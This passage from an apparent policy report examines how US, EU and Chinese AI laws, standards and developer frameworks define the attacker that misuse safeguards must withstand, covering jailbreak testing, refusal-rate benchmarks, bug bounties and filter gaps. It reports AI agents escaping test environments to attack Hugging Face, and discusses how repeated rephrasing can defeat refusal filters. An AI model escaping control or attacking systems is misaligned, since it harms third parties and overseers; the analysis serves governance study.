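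The ban on misleading statements may do more. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announced that its safeguards were robust against biological misuse but had tested them only with untrained volunteers, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading. The argument would fail if the company had disclosed that limit. The ban therefore gives companies a reason to disclose the attacker they assumed, but not to choose a stronger one. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and some would probably redact the details of the attacker.

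### The words New York dropped

New York first passed a stricter law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which required developers to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of "unauthorized access to, or misuse of, the frontier models", including "by sophisticated actors".

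This came closer to setting a minimum attacker for misuse than anything now in the state's law. "Sophisticated actors" can be read to cover misuse as well as break-ins, and on that reading a protocol that considered only amateurs would have been incomplete. But the act didn't define "sophisticated", so a developer could have met the requirement by considering either a skilled individual or a foreign intelligence service. The phrase also appeared in a clause on cybersecurity protections, so a developer could have argued that it had little to do with refusal training.

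Other parts of the original act dealt with misuse more directly. Developers had to test whether someone could misuse or modify the model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They had to have "appropriate safeguards" in place and could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to report any unauthorised use of a model or critical failure of technical controls that demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm, so a serious jailbreak could have been reportable before anyone was hurt. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

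Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original was due to take effect ninety days after it became law, so it seems to have been in force for eight days, from 19 to 27 March, which was too short for a court to interpret "sophisticated actors".

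The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeals the earlier article and adopts most of California's wording, including the phrase "internal or external parties" and the narrow definition of cyberattacks. It also drops the reference to sophisticated actors and the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk. Under the amended text, a jailbreak is a reportable incident only if it leads to harm that the act calls catastrophic. The amendment lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

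New York's version still differs from California's in ways that could affect the choice of attacker. Under New York's, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while under California's it must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A vague statement that the company considers a range of threat actors might meet California's requirement but not New York's. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, and the office may consider further publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. Without new legislation, the office could probably require developers to publish the attackers they assume. It is less clear whether the office could set a minimum attacker, since the act is mostly about disclosure.

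### California's earlier attempt

The other text to mention sophisticated actors was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required reasonable protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification of a model, including by "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled group, often working for a state, that can stay undetected in a computer network for months. By giving this example, the bill hinted at the intended attacker more clearly than New York's text. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling critical harm.

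Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out the largest models and lacked an empirical basis, rather than to its treatment of attackers. He then set up a working group to propose an alternative, and its report led to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), presents SB 1047 as an attempt to prevent catastrophic harms and calls the new bill "narrower than its predecessor", with a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB 53 dropped the description of the attacker along with the duty of care, probably because a law about disclosure has less need to describe an attacker.

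President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, similarly required companies to report how they protected the training of powerful models against "sophisticated threats" and what their red-teaming found. The first reporting duty concerned tampering and theft more than misuse.

### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois added independent checks to the same basic scheme. Its SB 315 generally tracks the California and New York laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so it presumably also lets the developer's framework specify the misuser. The penalties equal New York's, and private individuals can't sue under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

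Large developers must pay for an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The auditor must have proven competence, including technical expertise in AI safety, and pass checks for conflicts of interest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors must receive unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the act. An auditor could therefore read a description of the attacker that the company redacted from the public version.

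But the auditor judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, in the words of Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A competent auditor should notice if a framework promises protection against a criminal group and the company tested only against novices. If the framework mentions only novices and the tests match it, the auditor has little to object to. Because the audit makes promises harder to break, some companies may be tempted to promise less.

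Legal commentators disagree about when the rest of the act takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives 1 January 2027 for most of it, which would leave companies a year to write frameworks before audits begin in January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the framework duty also starts in January 2028.

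### The federal government

As of March 2026, Congress had not replaced these state laws, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described a state-led approach "in the absence of federal legislation." President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at limiting state AI regulation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as part of a wider dispute over who should govern AI. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it can't repeal them by itself, and it doesn't specify an attacker that misuse safeguards must resist.

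A federal statute could remove SB 53's framework duty without replacing it, because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. For incident reporting only, both states also let developers meet federal rules instead of the state's if officials designate the federal rules as equivalent. A federal standard for safeguards would not automatically replace state requirements, though developers would have to explain how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks.

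### China's rules on malicious users

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not systems that a company uses only internally or for research. The measures deal with malicious users more directly than the American laws do. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must take steps such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or terminating the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

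This is a duty to react that starts when the provider discovers the activity, so an attacker who goes unnoticed doesn't trigger it. The measures don't specify how hard the provider must look or how skilled an attacker its monitoring should be able to catch.

The rules on content are much broader. Providers must not generate prohibited material, which includes incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and obscenity, and they are legally responsible as producers of online content. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report it. These duties apply regardless of who obtained the content or how. Read literally, the rules make a provider responsible for prohibited output even if a team of experts spent a month extracting it. No provider can meet that standard perfectly, so in practice officials decide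 which failures to punish.

A strict rule of this kind doesn't need to specify an attacker, but it gives providers little idea of how much protection is enough. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Technical standards specify much of what these assessments involve.

Chinese rules on real-name registration also affect an attacker's resources. If people need a phone number linked to an identity document to open an account, a casual misuser will probably find it harder to replace a banned account than in countries where an email address is enough.

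### Judging care after the event

California's suit against OpenAI gives some idea of how a court might judge a developer's precautions after an attack. The attackers were OpenAI's own AI agents, so the case isn't about misuse. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns an incident in July, when agents running on experimental models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

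The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. Because he isn't suing for negligence, the case doesn't directly test the duty of reasonable care. But part of his argument resembles a negligence claim. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have planned for hundreds of cooperating agents even if no rule described them.

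Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which looks more like enforcement of a framework. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has said that the July incident didn't affect its customer data or services, and that it is isolating its test environments better and adding monitoring. Bonta wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, which would be trivial unless the court counted very many violations.

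Misuse would be harder to judge than this incident, because the harm would come through a human criminal's actions. Under the original RAISE Act, harm caused by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Under that test, a company might be liable for harm caused by a novice who used a public jailbreak, but not by a state that spent a year inventing a new one. The amended act has no such test, but it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

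A more direct test of reasonable care may come from Florida, whose attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *Now Everyone Is Holding the Grenade* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of releasing and marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. If a court decides the negligence claims, it will have to say what a careful developer would have anticipated, though the answer may depend heavily on the facts of the case.

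Private groups are also suing. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Like Bonta's case, it is about AI agents that acted without human control. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law gives these plaintiffs another way to sue.

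SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that their duties add to those under other laws. A developer whose framework assumes a novice attacker could therefore follow it exactly and still lose a negligence case over misuse by a chemist.

### The laws compared

| Text | Closest it comes to describing an attacker | Misuse or unauthorised access | Minimum attacker for misuse | What the developer must do | Status |
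|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Adversarial testing" | Both | None | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "Unauthorised third parties" | Interference with high-risk systems | None | Make the system resilient | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Figures for thieves | Both, but figures only for theft | None | Keep the commitments it signed | Voluntary |
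| California SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | Unauthorised access; misuse only as a catastrophic risk | None | Publish a framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | "Internal or external parties" | Same as California | None | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably left to the framework | Similar to California and New York | Apparently none | Publish a framework, follow it and pay for audits | Audits from 2028 |
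| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | "Sophisticated actors" | Both | Mentioned but not defined | Describe protections; use appropriate safeguards | Replaced in March 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | "Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" | Both | Mentioned but not defined | Use reasonable protections and take reasonable care | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| China's Interim Measures | Users engaged in illegal activity | Misuse | None | Act against users it discovers; answer for prohibited content | In force since August 2023 |
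| US negligence law | Whoever was reasonably foreseeable | Depends on the case | Decided afterwards by a court | Take reasonable care | Binding |

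## Do technical standards fix an attacker, a test or a list of controls?

AI laws largely leave the attacker unspecified. Technical standards could supply that detail, because regulators often rely on them for what a statute omits. So far, none of the main published standards on AI security specifies how capable a misuser safeguards must be able to stop. The British and European standards list controls, and a Chinese standard sets a test. A European draft has a clause on what testers should assume the attacker knows, but its full text is behind a paywall.

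A standard for door locks could specify a control, a test or an attacker. It could require a steel bolt, require the lock to survive 100 hammer blows, or require it to keep out a burglar who has a crowbar and five minutes. An inspector can check for the bolt in seconds, but the bolt doesn't help if the burglar takes the door off its hinges. The hammer test gives a clear result but doesn't show whether the lock can be picked. The burglar requirement covers anything a person could try with a crowbar in five minutes, but to check it, the inspector has to find someone to attempt the break-in.

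### Lists of controls

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. The government wrote it partly as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and ETSI (2025) counts 72 provisions in it. In December 2025 it became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and the wording barely changed across the three documents.

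Both the British code and the ETSI standard require companies to design AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". They define an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. A jailbreak arguably fits this definition, which doesn't limit the attacker's skill, time or money. Taken literally, the requirement therefore covers every such attack, and no chatbot could meet it.

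In practice, another provision sets a limit by requiring companies that run AI systems to consider several factors when choosing controls, including the cost of the controls and the company's own "corporate risk tolerance". The company therefore decides what failure rate to tolerate.

The provision on threat modelling requires companies to analyse threats and manage security risks ("shall"), but only recommends that their threat modelling include regular reviews and cover attacks specific to AI ("should"). The examples are data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). All three are methods, and none is a jailbreak. A company could write a threat model that lists only methods like these and never consider who might use them.

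The rules on testing are similar. Developers must test a system before they release it, and they should use independent testers with relevant skills. Neither document specifies how long the testers should try or what result the system must achieve. A developer that offers a programming interface must apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on how fast customers can send requests. This slows an attacker down, but the developer chooses the limit.

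Both documents are mainly about attacks on AI systems rather than misuse by their users. Users appear mostly as people whom companies should inform and protect. One ETSI provision, however, recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give users "unintended influence over the system", which could include jailbreaks. Another recommends telling users which uses the company prohibits, but this will do little to deter someone who wants to make a weapon.

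ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) has sections on threat agents and threat modelling, but it groups the attacker's goals under confidentiality and under integrity and availability, with no separate heading for misuse. ETSI's main standard lists the NIST taxonomy as optional reading, in the 2023 edition that NIST had replaced nine months earlier. A report that ETSI planned when it announced the standard may be more relevant to misuse. It is to apply the standard's principles to generative AI, including deepfakes and disinformation, and to add more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

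A small firm without a security team can follow a list of controls, and an auditor can confirm that the firm keeps logs or has an incident plan without considering who might attack it. Many break-ins presumably succeed because a company neglected basic controls. But a firm can have every control on the list and still not know whether a determined user would get past them. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI's companion document on assessing whether a company conforms was still in development in January 2026.

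NIST is working on something similar. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft (IR 8596) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and "thwarting" attacks by people who use AI. The guidance on thwarting attacks is meant to help the targeted organisation withstand them, whereas a misuse safeguard is meant to stop the model from helping the attacker. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to use them in a fuller public draft. When the preliminary draft came out, NIST was still developing "control overlays", which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems.

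### A fixed test

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), is much more exact. It lists 31 risks in a model's output, including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information, and describes how to test for them with banks of prepared questions.

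| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions in the last row prevent a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs, where a cautious model might refuse harmless questions.

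Only the 90% figure appears in the main text as a requirement. The refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". The provider builds the banks and should update them at least once a month.

The test does not include an adaptive attacker. The tester draws questions at random, puts them to the model and counts the acceptable answers. The tester never changes a question after a refusal and tries again.

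A fixed set of questions therefore implies a weak attacker, even though the standard doesn't name one. This attacker asks each question once, learns nothing from the refusals and then gives up. Someone actually trying to misuse the system needs only one question that works and can keep trying until they find it.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of forbidden questions, just enough to pass, and a user tries different wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

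1 − 0.95^n

After 14 attempts the user is slightly more likely than not to have succeeded, and after 60 the chance is about 95%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. A model may refuse a request however the user words it, which would make the true chance lower. But a skilled user learns from each refusal, which would make it higher, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest.

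Averages can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 questions about the promotion of terrorism or extremism. If a model answered all 20 and refused the other 480, its refusal rate would be 96%, and it would pass. It would usually pass on a random sample of 300 questions as well. It could also pass the broader content test, where only 50 of the 2,000 questions need to cover terrorism and extremism. The provider would still be breaking China's rules on prohibited content.

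The provider also controls how hard the questions are. It could include well-known jailbreaks, so that the test represents an attacker who copies jailbreaks from the internet, though perhaps not the newest ones. Or it could write blunt questions that any model would refuse. Two providers could therefore both report 95% after testing against very different attackers. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to train the model and then retesting it. If a provider used the same questions for both, a pass might show only that the model had learned those questions.

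Officials could reduce some of these problems by using their own secret bank of questions, since the standard is also meant as a reference for government departments and outside evaluators. Results would be easier to compare and the test would be harder to rehearse for, but the questions still wouldn't adapt.

The standard addresses deliberate attackers elsewhere. Providers must monitor what users type to prevent "malicious input attacks", including injection attacks and data theft. But the assessor checks this by reading the provider's documents and logs, without attempting an attack. Providers must also announce that they will take measures such as suspending service when a user enters illegal material repeatedly or reaches a daily limit the provider chooses for such entries. These measures could matter more than the refusal rate. If the limit were ten a day, the user who needed 14 attempts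 would have to come back the next day or find another account.

The standard's purpose helps explain why it doesn't specify an attacker. The Chinese word *ānquán* in its title can mean either "safety" or "security". Translators for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly chose "safety" because they judged that the standard was written mainly to address accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. The test does cover some misuse, since it measures what a model will tell its users. But help with making a weapon is not listed separately among the 31 risks, although a provider could include it under national security or terrorism.

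### A clause about the attacker

The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), seems to come closest to fixing an attacker. CEN and CENELEC are writing most of the standards for the EU AI Act, and this one is meant to support the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in Article 15. Its chapter on testing has a clause headed "Attacker knowledge assumptions", and later clauses cover red-team testing and "Acceptance criteria".

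The requirements in these clauses aren't public. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft, costs at least €149.80, and the free sample ends partway through the definitions. The clause on attacker knowledge might require testers to know everything about the model, or it might let the provider decide how much they know and write down its reasons.

In the standard's table of contents, the clause on attacker knowledge starts on the same page as three others, so it is probably no more than a few paragraphs long. No heading mentions the attacker's skill, time or money. The clause on acceptance criteria more likely explains how providers should set a tolerated failure rate than sets one itself, because it too is short and the standard covers systems too varied for one figure to suit them all.

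According to its scope clause, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal. But the introduction allows a provider to replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another if it justifies the choice in its documentation. The stated aim is "appropriate" resilience, with no guarantee against every attack. Providers could therefore have a lot of choice over the attacker if the exception is read generously, but little if the criteria are read strictly.

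Like Article 15, the draft is mainly about outsiders who interfere with a system, but its definitions also include "direct prompt injection", in which someone gives a system crafted instructions to make it behave contrary to its intended use. Many jailbreaks would fit that definition, so the standard may cover some misuse, such as when a job applicant prompts a recruitment chatbot to give them a high score. A provider can also apply the standard to systems that aren't high-risk, but the draft wasn't written to address people who want a general-purpose chatbot's help with a weapon.

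Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are preparing their own document on security threats to AI, ISO/IEC 27090. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC used its definition of data poisoning with small changes. Like the examples in ETSI's standard, that definition identifies a method of attack and would apply to any attacker, whether a student or an intelligence service.

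### Who has to follow the standards

Few of these documents bind anyone directly. The UK government uses "shall" throughout its code but explains that the word marks a requirement of a voluntary code. When ETSI's version became a European Standard, national standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by 30 September 2026, but companies can still ignore it.

Pressure may come from customers instead. Under ETSI's standard, a company that works with an outside supplier must check that supplier and should make sure it follows the standard too. A large buyer could therefore use contracts to impose the controls on many smaller firms. But the standard doesn't define the attacker, so a buyer who wanted protection against a particular one would have to describe it in the contract.

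The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the Chinese standard as "recommended", as the T in its number indicates, but the standard also supports the filing and registration of AI services that could influence public opinion. A provider that needs officials to accept its filing therefore has a strong reason to meet the figures, including those marked "for reference". However, the translators' introduction questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

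The European draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), could carry the most legal weight if it becomes a harmonised standard. In June 2026, its catalogue entry listed it as not harmonised and gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted exceptional measures to have the key AI standards ready by the end of 2026, so that date is slightly late. Publication in January would still leave companies more than ten months before the first Article 15 duties apply in December 2027.

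If the final text requires testers to assume a well-informed attacker, and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, companies that want the presumption of compliance will have to test against that attacker. The requirement probably still wouldn't specify how much time and money the attacker has, and it wouldn't apply to the misuse safeguards that Article 55 requires for the most capable general-purpose models.

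## How do developers choose the attacker when the rules leave it open?

Leading AI companies tend to start by asking whom a model could help. Their safety frameworks describe, for example, someone with a science degree who could make a known weapon with the model's advice but probably not without it. A company uses this description to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It must also decide who might try to bypass those safeguards and who might try to steal the model weights. These three attackers can differ, and a company may describe one in detail and barely mention the others.

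In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) searched companies' public frameworks and model reports for passages that matched the measures in the third draft of the EU Code. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They presented this as evidence of precedent, not of compliance, and it doesn't show that the companies had the same attacker in mind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all since published new or revised frameworks.

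### Three attackers in one policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, shows how far the three attackers can differ. A model crosses the policy's first threshold if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. For this threshold, the policy describes the attackers as follows.

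| | Person who makes the capability dangerous | Person the safeguards should stop | Person who might steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Individual users and relatively small teams | Opportunistic thieves |
| Access | Help from the model | Anthropic's products | Not stated |
| Skill | For example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | Not stated | Not stated |
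| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Money | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Expressly excluded | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody in this version; an earlier one excluded some insiders |
| Evidence or measures offered | Capability tests | Filters, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence | Security controls |

The first two columns differ. A "relatively small team" could be three people who break AI safeguards for a living and have no science degrees. Anthropic wants a strong case that jailbreaks are difficult to use "reliably, sustainably", so a trick that works once and then stops working would not defeat the safeguard. This narrows the attacker's goal, but Anthropic doesn't say how many successes would be too many.

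The second and third descriptions also come from the policy's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet these recommendations continuously at this first threshold but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. Its own plan is to maintain or improve its current protections, including filters on requests and answers that are at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". Because this minimum is defined by an earlier product, anyone who wants to know which attacker it implies has to find out who could get past the earlier filters.

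Anthropic's second threshold covers new weapons. A model crosses it if a "well-resourced team" could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the work. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic therefore specifies the attacker's rough budget and level of expertise, but still no time limit.

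For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers could reliably jailbreak a model, or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It suggests security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop a standard state operation. Its own plan promises only protections "at least as strong" as those for the first threshold, applied to a wider range of requests. So although the threshold is defined in terms of a team with millions of dollars, Anthropic could keep its promise with filters no stronger than those it uses against people with undergraduate degrees.

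GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Anthropic argues that it can't make the world safe alone, because if careful companies stop to build stronger protections while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument against promising expensive security unilaterally, but a weaker one for leaving the attacker out of the company's own plan, since Anthropic could, without slowing its research, state which attackers its present filters can stop.

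Anthropic specifies the strongest attackers only at the threshold for automated research, which covers models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that threshold, it recommends safeguards against any user or team, "including those backed by top-tier states", and against insiders as senior as the chief executive. As an exception, developers that all accept a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as potential thieves. Anthropic's own plan at this level includes ambitious security research but, again, does not guarantee that such attackers would fail.

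### Who plays the attacker in the tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the people who stood in for some of these attackers. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations and has looser restrictions on biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 models, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

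Most of the people who tested the 5.1 model for biological and chemical risks used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. That is the right choice for measuring what the model can do, but it left the testers few safeguards to get past. Their results therefore show how much an attacker would gain after defeating the safeguards, but not how hard that would be.

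Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated its help 0. With so few raters, selecting a different chemist could noticeably change the result.

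Another exercise came closer to the well-resourced team. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered pathogen. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the judges couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without the model. This suggests that developers shouldn't assume an attacker needs much specialist knowledge, because the model can supply a good deal of it. But the exercise tested only planning, not laboratory work.

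Expertise still helped in other ways. The model made mistakes, such as quantities that were off by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. The same leak in a filter could therefore help a trained biologist much more than a novice, even if the novice found it first.

Anthropic lists its safeguards as real-time filters, limits on who can use the model without them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and quick fixes for jailbreaks. It judges the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be low but "still not negligible". In cybersecurity, it reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Severity here is Anthropic's own measure, and the company has proposed a scale because, it says, the field has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. How reassuring the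 result is therefore depends on what Anthropic counts as critical and how hard the testers tried.

The US government imposed export controls after a jailbreak of Anthropic's models. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in July 2026, a new filter blocked that jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This is evidence that the filter stops attackers who copy the known technique, but attackers who can invent another may succeed more often.

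Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks, allow for more inventive attackers. Anthropic set a goal of making its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. In October, Anthropic (2026) declared the goal met. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties run on its biological weapons filters from April to September. Both used the same eight questions and three generations of filters.

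A bug bounty is a more useful benchmark than a fixed list of questions because bounty hunters adapt. Using one as a benchmark makes them a kind of standard attacker, but their strength depends on the prize, since a larger reward would presumably attract better people and persuade them to try for longer. Most people skilled enough to help a state build weapons probably don't take part in bug bounties.

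### People who don't meet the filters

A safeguard can also fail to cover a potential attacker because the company trusts them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' traffic. However strong the filters were, they could not have stopped a contractor who wanted forbidden advice during those eleven months.

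The vetted organisations that use Mythos raise a similar problem. It makes sense to give vaccine researchers fewer restrictions than the public, since the filters would otherwise block much of their work. But someone who joins an approved laboratory, or steals a colleague's password, faces weaker safeguards than a stranger. The attacker then needs to be good at getting through an identity check or a job interview, which a red team that only writes prompts won't measure.

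### How the other companies describe the attacker

The five companies' frameworks start from different places.

| Company | Current framework | How the company approaches the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds for known weapons; a well-resourced team for new ones |
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025, with a compliance document from May 2026 | A novice with some relevant technical background for known biological and chemical threats; an expert for new ones |
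| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, April 2026 | For weight security, insiders and well-resourced non-state actors |
| Meta | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, April 2026 | Starts from catastrophic risks in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control |
| xAI | *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, June 2026 | Treats vulnerability to jailbreaks as part of a model's "abuse potential" |

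Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the novice and the expert to set the level of capability at which it requires safeguards. Neither necessarily describes the person who will attack those safeguards. The safeguards have to work against malicious users, but the framework doesn't specify how much money or time those users have. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI did leave room for better evidence in individual cases, but the criticism of the framework itself is fair because it sets no maximum failure rate for the safeguards.

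The categories of novice and expert are less useful in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI defines the critical level mainly by what a model can do without human help, such as finding and exploiting serious flaws in well-protected systems. An attacker with access to such a model needs little hacking skill. The skill that matters most is then the ability to get past the model's safeguards, which is the attacker skill that company frameworks describe least.

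Google DeepMind has been more specific about thieves. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* based its first threshold for weapons of mass destruction on how much a model could help actors with low to medium resources. Version 3.1 (2026) raised the security standard for misuse risks. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new "Security Level 2+" extends RAND's SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors.

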